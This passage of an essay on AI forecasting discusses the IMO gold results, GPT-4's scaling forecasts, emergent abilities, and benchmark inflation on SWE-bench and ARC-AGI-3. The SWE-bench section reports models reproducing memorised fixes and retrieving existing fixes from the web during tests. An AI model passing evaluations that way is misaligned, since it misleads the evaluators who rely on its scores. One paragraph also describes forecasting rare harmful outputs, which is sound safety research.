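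Before that contest, he posted much fuller criteria on Manifold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary mathematical language or in a formal one that a computer can check. It had to reach the gold threshold without partial credit, within four and a half hours for each day's problems. He would assume that a system had taken too long if it seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing and its developer didn't disclose the running time. A company could do its own grading if its conclusion looked defensible.

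He counted an AI as "built before the IMO" if the software was written, the computers existed and somebody had already chosen which system to run. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold, but it could divide the computing for a single attempt among a hundred approaches. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest. He said he would have raised his probability to 10% if the AI had been allowed until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems, and far higher if any past contest had counted.

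A more basic difficulty was that some problems are hard for people but can be solved by brute calculation. To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, Christiano had fixed a rule in advance. It selected problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In either of those cases it selected problem 3. A reader pointed out that the rule could select an inequality with a one-line machine proof. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 10% chance of such a problem over four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That alone implied a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had forecast. He did not change his forecast, and said he should lose credit if it happened.

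Another reader, who had served on the jury of a contest considered harder than the IMO, thought the gap between Christiano's two numbers was too small. He wrote that the five easiest problems at the 2015 IMO were all of kinds that a dedicated program might handle. Such a program could score 35 points and still be nowhere near solving problem 6, which was in combinatorics.

### The results of 2024 and 2025

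AI came close to gold in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems for 28 points. *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest* (Quach, 2024) put the gold threshold at 29. Without partial credit, the systems would have needed a fifth complete solution to gain that one point. They also took longer than the contest allows.

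The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model two days later. Each scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, and neither solved problem 6. Both were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

The evidence for Google's score is better than the evidence for OpenAI's. IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists, rather than IMO coordinators, grade each proof independently and agree on a score, according to the statement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. OpenAI also stated that its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access.

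The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into such results. In a comment quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, lets them work together, hints at good approaches and submits only the best solution. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to past problems. Christiano's criteria allowed such preparation, but ruled out changes made after seeing the problems.

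Google's result therefore seems sufficient for Yudkowsky to win his bit. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which was problem 6 by his rule, but he earned nothing because Yudkowsky had never given a competing probability. The former juror had described the 2025 score three years earlier, when he wrote of 35 points with a combinatorics problem unsolved. However, he had been thinking of special-purpose solvers, and the 2025 systems were general language models.

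Shortly before the contest, Christiano said on Manifold that in 2022 he had worried about a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year with a low threshold. He thought the 2024 result matched this fairly well. He had considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and in 2025 none did. He also said that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

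### What other forecasters expected

Most other people who gave numbers in 2022 did no better than Christiano. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament held that year with 169 participants, including specialists in the topics and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. The superforecasters gave gold by July 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%.

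Forecasts of when an AI would win gold moved much earlier before any AI had won a medal. In a series quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast was 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. The biggest revision, of 14 years, came two years before the silver-medal result.

Traders on Manifold at one point put the probability at 85%, but by July 2025 it was back below 50%, partly because nobody was reporting very high scores on similar contests. The doubt was therefore partly about whether a company had a strong system and would enter it, rather than about how fast AI was improving.

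Before the contest, Greg Burnham published a forecast that gave AlphaProof alone a 70% chance of gold. Nearly all of that came from the possibility that the exam would have at most one hard combinatorics problem, and he wrote that gold on such an exam would make headlines but reveal little about new capabilities. The exam did have at most one such problem, but he had not expected a language model to win gold so soon.

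### A surprise is not a discontinuity

A result is a surprise if it differs from what somebody expected, and a discontinuity if it departs from the earlier trend. Either can occur without the other. The R-7 missile, for example, was far ahead of its trend but foreseeable.

The size of a surprise also depends on the forecaster, and can be measured as −log₂ of the probability they gave the event. Gold was a surprise of 5.4 bits to a superforecaster who had said 2.3% in 2022, but only 1.3 bits to a trader who said 40% just before the contest. Christiano doubled his estimate from 4% to 8% during one discussion, with no new progress in AI, because he had looked at the old problems. He later said that this part of his error wasn't really about AI forecasting, and put it down to people overestimating the difficulty of tasks in their own field.

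Forecasters can also miss an existing trend. In the tournament, a simple rule that extended each current trend did better than individual participants across the 38 questions with known answers. This shows that a forecaster's expectation is a poor substitute for a baseline, but not that the rule would have predicted gold, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule.

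There was hardly any baseline for Olympiad gold. Christiano said in 2021 that the field was too young for extrapolation and had no real benchmarks. The official scores since then, 28 and 35, are only two data points, and they come from different kinds of system working under different time limits. The medal is an even worse measure because it is either won or not, so an AI that improved by the same small amount every month would still go from no gold to gold on a single day.

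The difficulty of the problems AI systems can solve is a better measure. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. His ratings are subjective, but people in the olympiad world respect them.

| 2025 problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
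| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty in 2024, and Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in the spring of 2025. The hardest problem that either gold-medal system solved was rated 25. This measure shows no jump, and could hardly have shown one, because the 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Epoch AI concludes that the result showed incremental progress, mostly in reliability, since each system had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs. The failure on problem 6 rules out only extremely rapid progress.

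The post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* uses time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate. OpenAI's o3, released about three months before the Olympiad, could do 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. The post adds six months because laboratories have models before the public does. If the time horizon doubles every three months, it grows from 20 minutes to 160 in those nine months, well above the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem.

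This calculation alone can't settle whether the result was on trend, because its answer depends on the assumptions and the starting point. METR's tasks were mostly software work, and the post shortened the doubling time from four months to three because mathematics is easier to verify. With a four-month doubling time, the calculation gives about 95 minutes, which is only just enough, and also removing the six-month allowance reduces it to about 34. A critic in the discussion started instead from Deep Think's score of about 50% on the American olympiad in May. Going from 50% to 80% reliability would take about two doublings, or six months, but only two months had passed, so by this estimate the gold came well ahead of trend. The post's writer said that he had also made the prediction beforehand.

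The case for a real break is strongest for general language models, rather than for AI as a whole. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model on the 2025 problems, got about 31% of the points, while the two experimental models got 83%. The forecaster thebayesian wrote in *thebayesian's Shortform* that Google's gold was unsurprising on such an easy exam, but that a gold from an ordinary reasoning model, of the kind OpenAI described, was a real surprise. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI credited new general-purpose techniques, and its researcher Noam Brown said the result had surprised many people inside the company.

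We still can't tell from those two scores whether the improvement came from a better method or from more computing. thebayesian thought it plausible that OpenAI's model was only slightly better than o3 and had made hundreds of attempts at each problem. Epoch AI mentions a UCLA professor who claimed to have got a gold-level result from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro with a different harness and no further training. Nobody had independently verified that claim when Epoch AI wrote about it, but if it is right, the jump from 31% to 83% required no new model.

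## GPT-4's coding score: a result forecast from smaller models

Forecasters of the Olympiad had hardly any earlier scores to extrapolate from. OpenAI had more evidence when it prepared GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. It had trained a series of much smaller models in the same way, and it used them to forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method and the outcome.

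OpenAI wanted such forecasts because nobody can tune a model of GPT-4's size by extensive trial and error. The company therefore developed training methods that gave predictable results across a wide range of model sizes.

One forecast concerned loss. OpenAI measured how well its models predicted the next piece of text in its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the curve

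L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. Because *b* is negative, the loss falls as compute grows. The fit used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from the run, and reported that the forecast was highly accurate.

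The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes Python functions of varying complexity. For a single problem, the pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that these rates approximately followed a power law:

−(mean of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k),

where the mean is over a set of problems, and α and *k* are positive constants.

In an invented example, the left side of the formula is 3 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%, and it halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Three such increases raise the typical pass rate to 22%, then 47%, then 69%. The pass rate rises unevenly, but the left side halves every time, so a forecaster who has measured a few small models can extend the pattern to a much larger one.

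The method needs some successes, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and very low rates are hard to estimate. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Then it registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before training began.

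OpenAI based this forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It called the predictions very accurate for the third-easiest of six groups of problems, the only group whose curve it published, and almost as good for the other five. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. On the whole benchmark, GPT-4 scored 67.0%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The forecast is good evidence that coding performance can be predicted from smaller models, but OpenAI trained the model, made the forecast and judged the result itself. Outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

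OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

These forecasts bear on Shulman's sign, a huge kink in the loss graph for automated programming. OpenAI measured both how well its models predicted existing code and how often they wrote code that works, and neither curve showed a kink for GPT-4. But both curves compare models that used the same training methods with different amounts of compute. If those methods were much better than GPT-3.5's, the small models would have benefited too, and the forecasts would still have succeeded. The forecasts therefore show that these scores changed as expected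 when OpenAI increased compute a thousandfold, but not how much GPT-4's training methods improved on GPT-3.5's.

### Abilities that small models lack

HumanEval was a favourable case for forecasting, because small models could already solve most of the problems occasionally. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had collected dozens of cases in which small models seemed to have no ability. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph, performance stays near random guessing until the model reaches some critical scale, then rises well above chance.

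One example is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right through several tenfold increases in training compute, until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, and models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

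The people who train a model can misread such a failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly similar design, with several times more compute than any model that had failed the test, and PaLM beat chance.

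*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed many of these jumps to the way researchers score answers. It found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

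They then tested the explanation on arithmetic with four models of the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by counting the wrong symbols in each, the jump became a steady improvement. Even under the strict metric, the smallest model scored above chance once they asked many more questions. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks by replacing a gradual measure with a strict one. To their knowledge, nobody had reported such jumps in these networks before.

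### Fifty steps that must all be right

Programming is especially prone to this effect because one error can make a whole program useless. Suppose a program has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The program then works with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Programs that work |
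|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from almost never writing a working program to succeeding more often than not. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 programs in a test, which would make it seem completely incapable.

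Even so, the change need not be sudden. If the error rate per step falls tenfold over five years at a constant pace, the share of working programs rises from 0.5% to 4%, 13%, 28%, 45% and finally 61%. This is fast, but anyone who tests a model every year will see the share rising. It looks like a leap if nobody has tested the models in between. The largest of the four GPT-3 models had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, which left a wide gap in size where an ability could develop unseen.

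The example also shows why OpenAI used logarithms. The logarithm of *p*⁵⁰ is 50 times the logarithm of *p*, which is roughly proportional to the error rate per step. When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the error rate falls tenfold, and the negative logarithm of the success rate over all 50 steps falls by about the same factor, from 5.3 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. A single misreading of the task will cause errors in many steps, and a model that can run its program and correct the mistakes will have a success rate above *p*⁵⁰.

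A more important objection is that people often care about the strict metric itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure of interest may be fundamentally discontinuous in many practical and policy settings. A customer wants a program that runs, and a cyberattack may need every step to succeed. An employer who can't delegate work to a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time may well delegate it to one that succeeds 61% of the time, even though accuracy per step rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

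Both sides are right, because a smooth measure helps to forecast a change and whole-task success shows how much the change matters. The consequences may not be gradual even if the measure improves smoothly.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

There is also evidence that some abilities really appear abruptly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already argued that strict scoring doesn't explain why the quality of a model's intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance, or why jumps also occur on simple classification tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced the strict scoring on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam with two gradual measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern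 on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

A later paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), reports that when models trained on addition differ only in their random starting values, their results fall into two clusters, even under a gradual measure of error. Some runs acquire the ability and others don't, so a researcher who trains one model of each size could mistake luck for a threshold.

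*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that abrupt gains in ability can come from learning attention patterns. Attention is the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier text it draws on. Models learned tasks such as copying a string abruptly, at different times in different training runs, and each gain coincided with learning a particular attention pattern. When the researchers transplanted the learned pattern into an earlier version of the model, the ability appeared sooner than it otherwise would have. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and in more of the runs.

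In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model.

Such abrupt gains are compatible with a smooth overall loss, because the loss is an average over everything a model predicts. Suppose a model can learn 1,000 separate skills, each instantly, and each accounts for a thousandth of the possible reduction in loss. If it learns about ten a week, the loss falls steadily, by about 1% of the possible reduction each week. Nobody could tell from the loss curve which week the model learned to find errors in programs. Barez and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, in which models learn skills at different times because some skills are useful for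 more common text than others.

Induction heads are a well-documented example of an abrupt change during training. They are the parts of a network that let a model guess that C comes next when a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B. In models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) into training. The overall loss showed only a small bump, but the difference between the loss at the 500th token of a text and the loss at the 50th changed abruptly in the same window. This difference shows how much a model gains from having more text to look back on.

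So GPT-4's smooth loss curve on OpenAI's code was weak evidence about individual programming skills. The HumanEval forecast was better evidence because OpenAI grouped the problems by difficulty. Grouping also guards against false thresholds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that averaging over easy and hard items can create an apparent threshold even when each group improves more smoothly. It recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when researchers change the metric, divide the items into groups or reword the task, and whether they can find a mechanism behind it.

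### Looking for an ability before it appears

Developers now routinely use small models to predict how large ones will perform, for example when choosing the mix of training data, according to *Signal and Noise* (2025). Predicting an ability that small models barely have is harder, and researchers have tried several approaches.

The simplest way to measure a very low success rate is to make many more attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, ten attempts will almost certainly all fail, while 10,000 will produce about ten successes, enough for a rough estimate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how well such estimates support forecasts. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on school and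 competition mathematics. They fitted a version of OpenAI's power law with an added constant for the errors that more compute wouldn't remove. For school problems, this constant was practically zero once the models had about 100 attempts.

They then predicted the results of the model that used the most compute from those that used less. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, or about 30 when they allowed 10,000 attempts. Both factors are much smaller than the 1,000 that OpenAI reported. They also tried a forecast based on the probability that a model assigns to a written-out correct solution. This made the fitted curve stable even when it was based on models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the predictions were about as accurate as the others overall.

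Rare events also matter after release, when a model receives far more requests than any tester can send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for a dangerous chemical. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of requests. Using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to about a factor of 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A developer can use the method to anticipate risks from heavier use of an existing model, but not to predict what the next model will be able to do.

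Snell and colleagues tried to predict whether the next model would acquire a given ability. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a task at a weaker general level than an ordinary model does, and that the shift grows with the number of examples. So they fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, noted the loss at which models began to succeed with each amount, and extrapolated to the few examples that an ordinary user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

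The researchers fitted the method to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that performed at or near chance, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It predicted the threshold well on all four benchmarks. It could do this with 4.3 times less compute than the threshold required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on school mathematics, but only 2.3 times less on grammar and 1.9 times less on common sense. If a developer increased training compute fourfold every year, this would give about a year's warning on MMLU and school mathematics, and about six months on common sense.

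The same researchers also tested Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a harder programming benchmark. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems on the first attempt. They predicted that the series would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the series, now several generations old, stopped at 70 billion, so the forecast only illustrates the method.

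A more recent approach forecasts a capability from changes inside the model during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values. Before a model can do induction, it has to form a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the training run.

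The experiment also tested for false alarms. In an artificial language where the simpler component was useful for its own sake, it formed in all ten models that the researchers had prevented from learning induction. A stricter rule that combined several internal signs gave no false alarms. The researchers recorded each prediction before the data existed. Barez and colleagues write that nearly all other evidence of internal early warning comes from studying a finished mechanism and then looking for traces of it in saved earlier versions of the model. The 2026 method still requires an ability whose internal precursor is already known, and it has so far succeeded in small models. Barez and colleagues consider real forecasting underdeveloped for broader abilities that matter for safety.

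### A new training method

All the forecasts assume that developers will train larger models in much the same way as smaller ones. The models that Snell and colleagues used differed meaningfully only in size and amount of training data, and they warn that a different architecture or training method could break the link between a model's loss and its abilities. They also doubt that researchers could learn much about AI agents by fine-tuning on a single task, because agents have to combine many skills.

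An outside forecaster who had tried to predict GPT-4 from public scaling laws came to a similar view. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, he wrote that the biggest limitation of his approach was its neglect of algorithmic advances, such as GPT-4's ability to take images as input.

Soon after GPT-4, developers began to train reasoning models and to use harnesses that let models run and correct their code. Benchmarks also moved from writing single functions to fixing problems in real software projects, as in SWE-bench. The HumanEval curve related one model family's pass rates only to training compute, so nobody could have used it to predict the effect of these changes.

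Once a developer has a new method, it can train a few small models with it and fit a new curve, but outsiders who know neither the method nor the amount of compute used can't do this.

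## SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3: what a steep rise in a test score shows

Outsiders follow AI progress mostly through public benchmarks, where a fast rise in scores is easy to mistake for a discontinuity. Two of the steepest rises were on SWE-bench, a test of programming on real software, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. When these benchmarks came out, the best models failed nearly every task.

### Repairing real software

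*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue is a message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before a programmer resolved it, and must resolve the issue by editing the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model solves a problem only if its code passes every test in two groups, which the model can't see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a repair that breaks something else. In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

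The high scores from later years were achieved on different sets of problems. OpenAI found that some of the original tests rejected correct repairs, so it had experts review 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro is a later test with longer and more realistic tasks.

| Set | Problems | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | 1.96% in October 2023 |
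| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 74.9%, then 80.9% six months later, in February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 23.3%, then 80.3% eight months later |

A single line from 1.96% to 80.9% would be misleading because it would count the removal of bad problems as progress by the models. Scores on the same set of problems aren't always comparable either. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group uses only 484 of the 500 problems and substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026.

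### What people expected in 2022

In 2022, DeepMind presented AlphaCode, which solved about a third of the programming-contest problems it attempted, and programmers argued about the limits of such systems. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a million candidate programs, discarded most of them by testing them on the problem's examples, and chose among the thousands that remained. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found this astounding compared with the AI of his student days, and felt confident that programming would now look different.

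A colleague of his cautioned that the number of candidates might have to grow exponentially with the length of the program, in which case the method could never produce long programs. Boaz Barak, in the comments, thought AlphaCode made fewer small mistakes than most people but could barely reason over longer stretches.

SWE-bench partly tests these doubts, because a repair often requires coordinated changes in several files. Claude 2's result seemed to confirm the doubts. The later scores count against them, even after a generous deduction for the faults described below. But nobody in this exchange predicted a score by a given date, so we can't grade their doubts as we can grade the odds on the Olympiad.

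Another reservation, which is harder to test, is that much of practical programming is working out what the customer wants. Aaronson agreed with a reader on this and thought it would probably be harder for AI. On SWE-bench the model has nobody to ask, and when OpenAI examined the failures, it found that some of the problems can't be solved reliably without asking.

### Faulty tests and known answers

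In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. It had asked at least six experienced engineers to review each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the task is to make a tool read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The hidden tests require a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

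The company also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software.

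These two faults distort the curve in opposite directions. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only 2.7 more points. The slowdown on Verified may therefore only mean that few sound problems were left to solve. But the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is only 30 problems, about as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. Memory could account for the whole gain, but this doesn't prove that it did, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of those near-impossible problems earlier models had also solved.

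OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks among the 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

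Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete work. The rest, roughly a quarter of the set, require things that the instructions omit or get wrong. If all of those were impossible, no model could score much above 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them, either by guessing well or because they had memorised the answer.

Models can also look up answers during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's researchers judged that in 63% of the problems Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web. When they blocked both sources, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% holds for the whole set, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the first score, but the model lost only 14 points without them, so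 it could apparently solve most of those problems by itself. The account is second-hand and Cursor has a competing model, but if the figures are right, most of the rise on SWE-bench Pro is real.

Such errors matter for safety as well as for ranking models, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key part of a risk level in the company's safety policy.

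### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests meant to show how far AI falls short of human learning, tried to rule out memorised answers by keeping most of its tasks secret. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the third test in the series, which consists of games. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

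ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different. ARC Prize tests commercial models on half of the private games. It had ten members of the public try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person would do worse, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

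The score depends on efficiency. If the human standard for a level is *h* actions (roughly the median among people who completed it) and the model needs *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many actions as the standard gets 25%. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there to save money. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third, so a model that completes the first three levels perfectly and no others gets 40%.

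When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Google's best model scored 0.40%, OpenAI's 0.20% and xAI's 0.10%.

By the summer, some newer models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%, but its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The technology news site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize tested in July. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which gives all models the same simple interface. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a noticeable "step-function change" in what the leading models can do.

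### Why the middle of the curve looks steep

A percentage score can't fall below 0 or exceed 100, so steady improvement tends to produce an S-shaped curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. To see whether the improvement itself sped up, one can convert each score *p* (written as a fraction) into its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 2% has log-odds of about −3.9 and 98% about 3.9. If a model's log-odds rise by one every month, a score of 0.5% becomes 1.3% after a month, which hardly anyone would notice, while a score of 50% becomes 73%. The slope of the score over time is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score, so it is about fifty times as large at 50% as at 0.5%.

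OpenAI's successive models on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the effect:

| Model | Score | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | −6.21 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | −5.52 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.47 | 7.4 | 3.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 | 54.9 | 2.99 |

The step to Astra is more than seven times as large as the previous one in percentage points, but the two are practically equal in log-odds.

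The best score by any developer leads to a similar result. It rose from 0.50% in March to 30.2% about four months later, and to 62.7% after another six weeks. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives about 40% in September, which would put Astra about three months ahead of trend. Extending the log-odds instead gives about 66%, slightly more than Astra achieved. The March score is so small that it could be off by a factor of two, but halving or doubling it only changes the log-odds forecast to 71% or 61%. Two points are a poor basis for any trend, but the apparent acceleration disappears with a change of scale, so it is weak evidence of a jump.

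The log-odds scale has a problem too, because it magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. With a different harness, Astra scored 98.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. This 1.3-point difference is probably noise, since more reasoning gave the worse score, but in log-odds it is almost as large as the rise from 0.50% to 7.8%.

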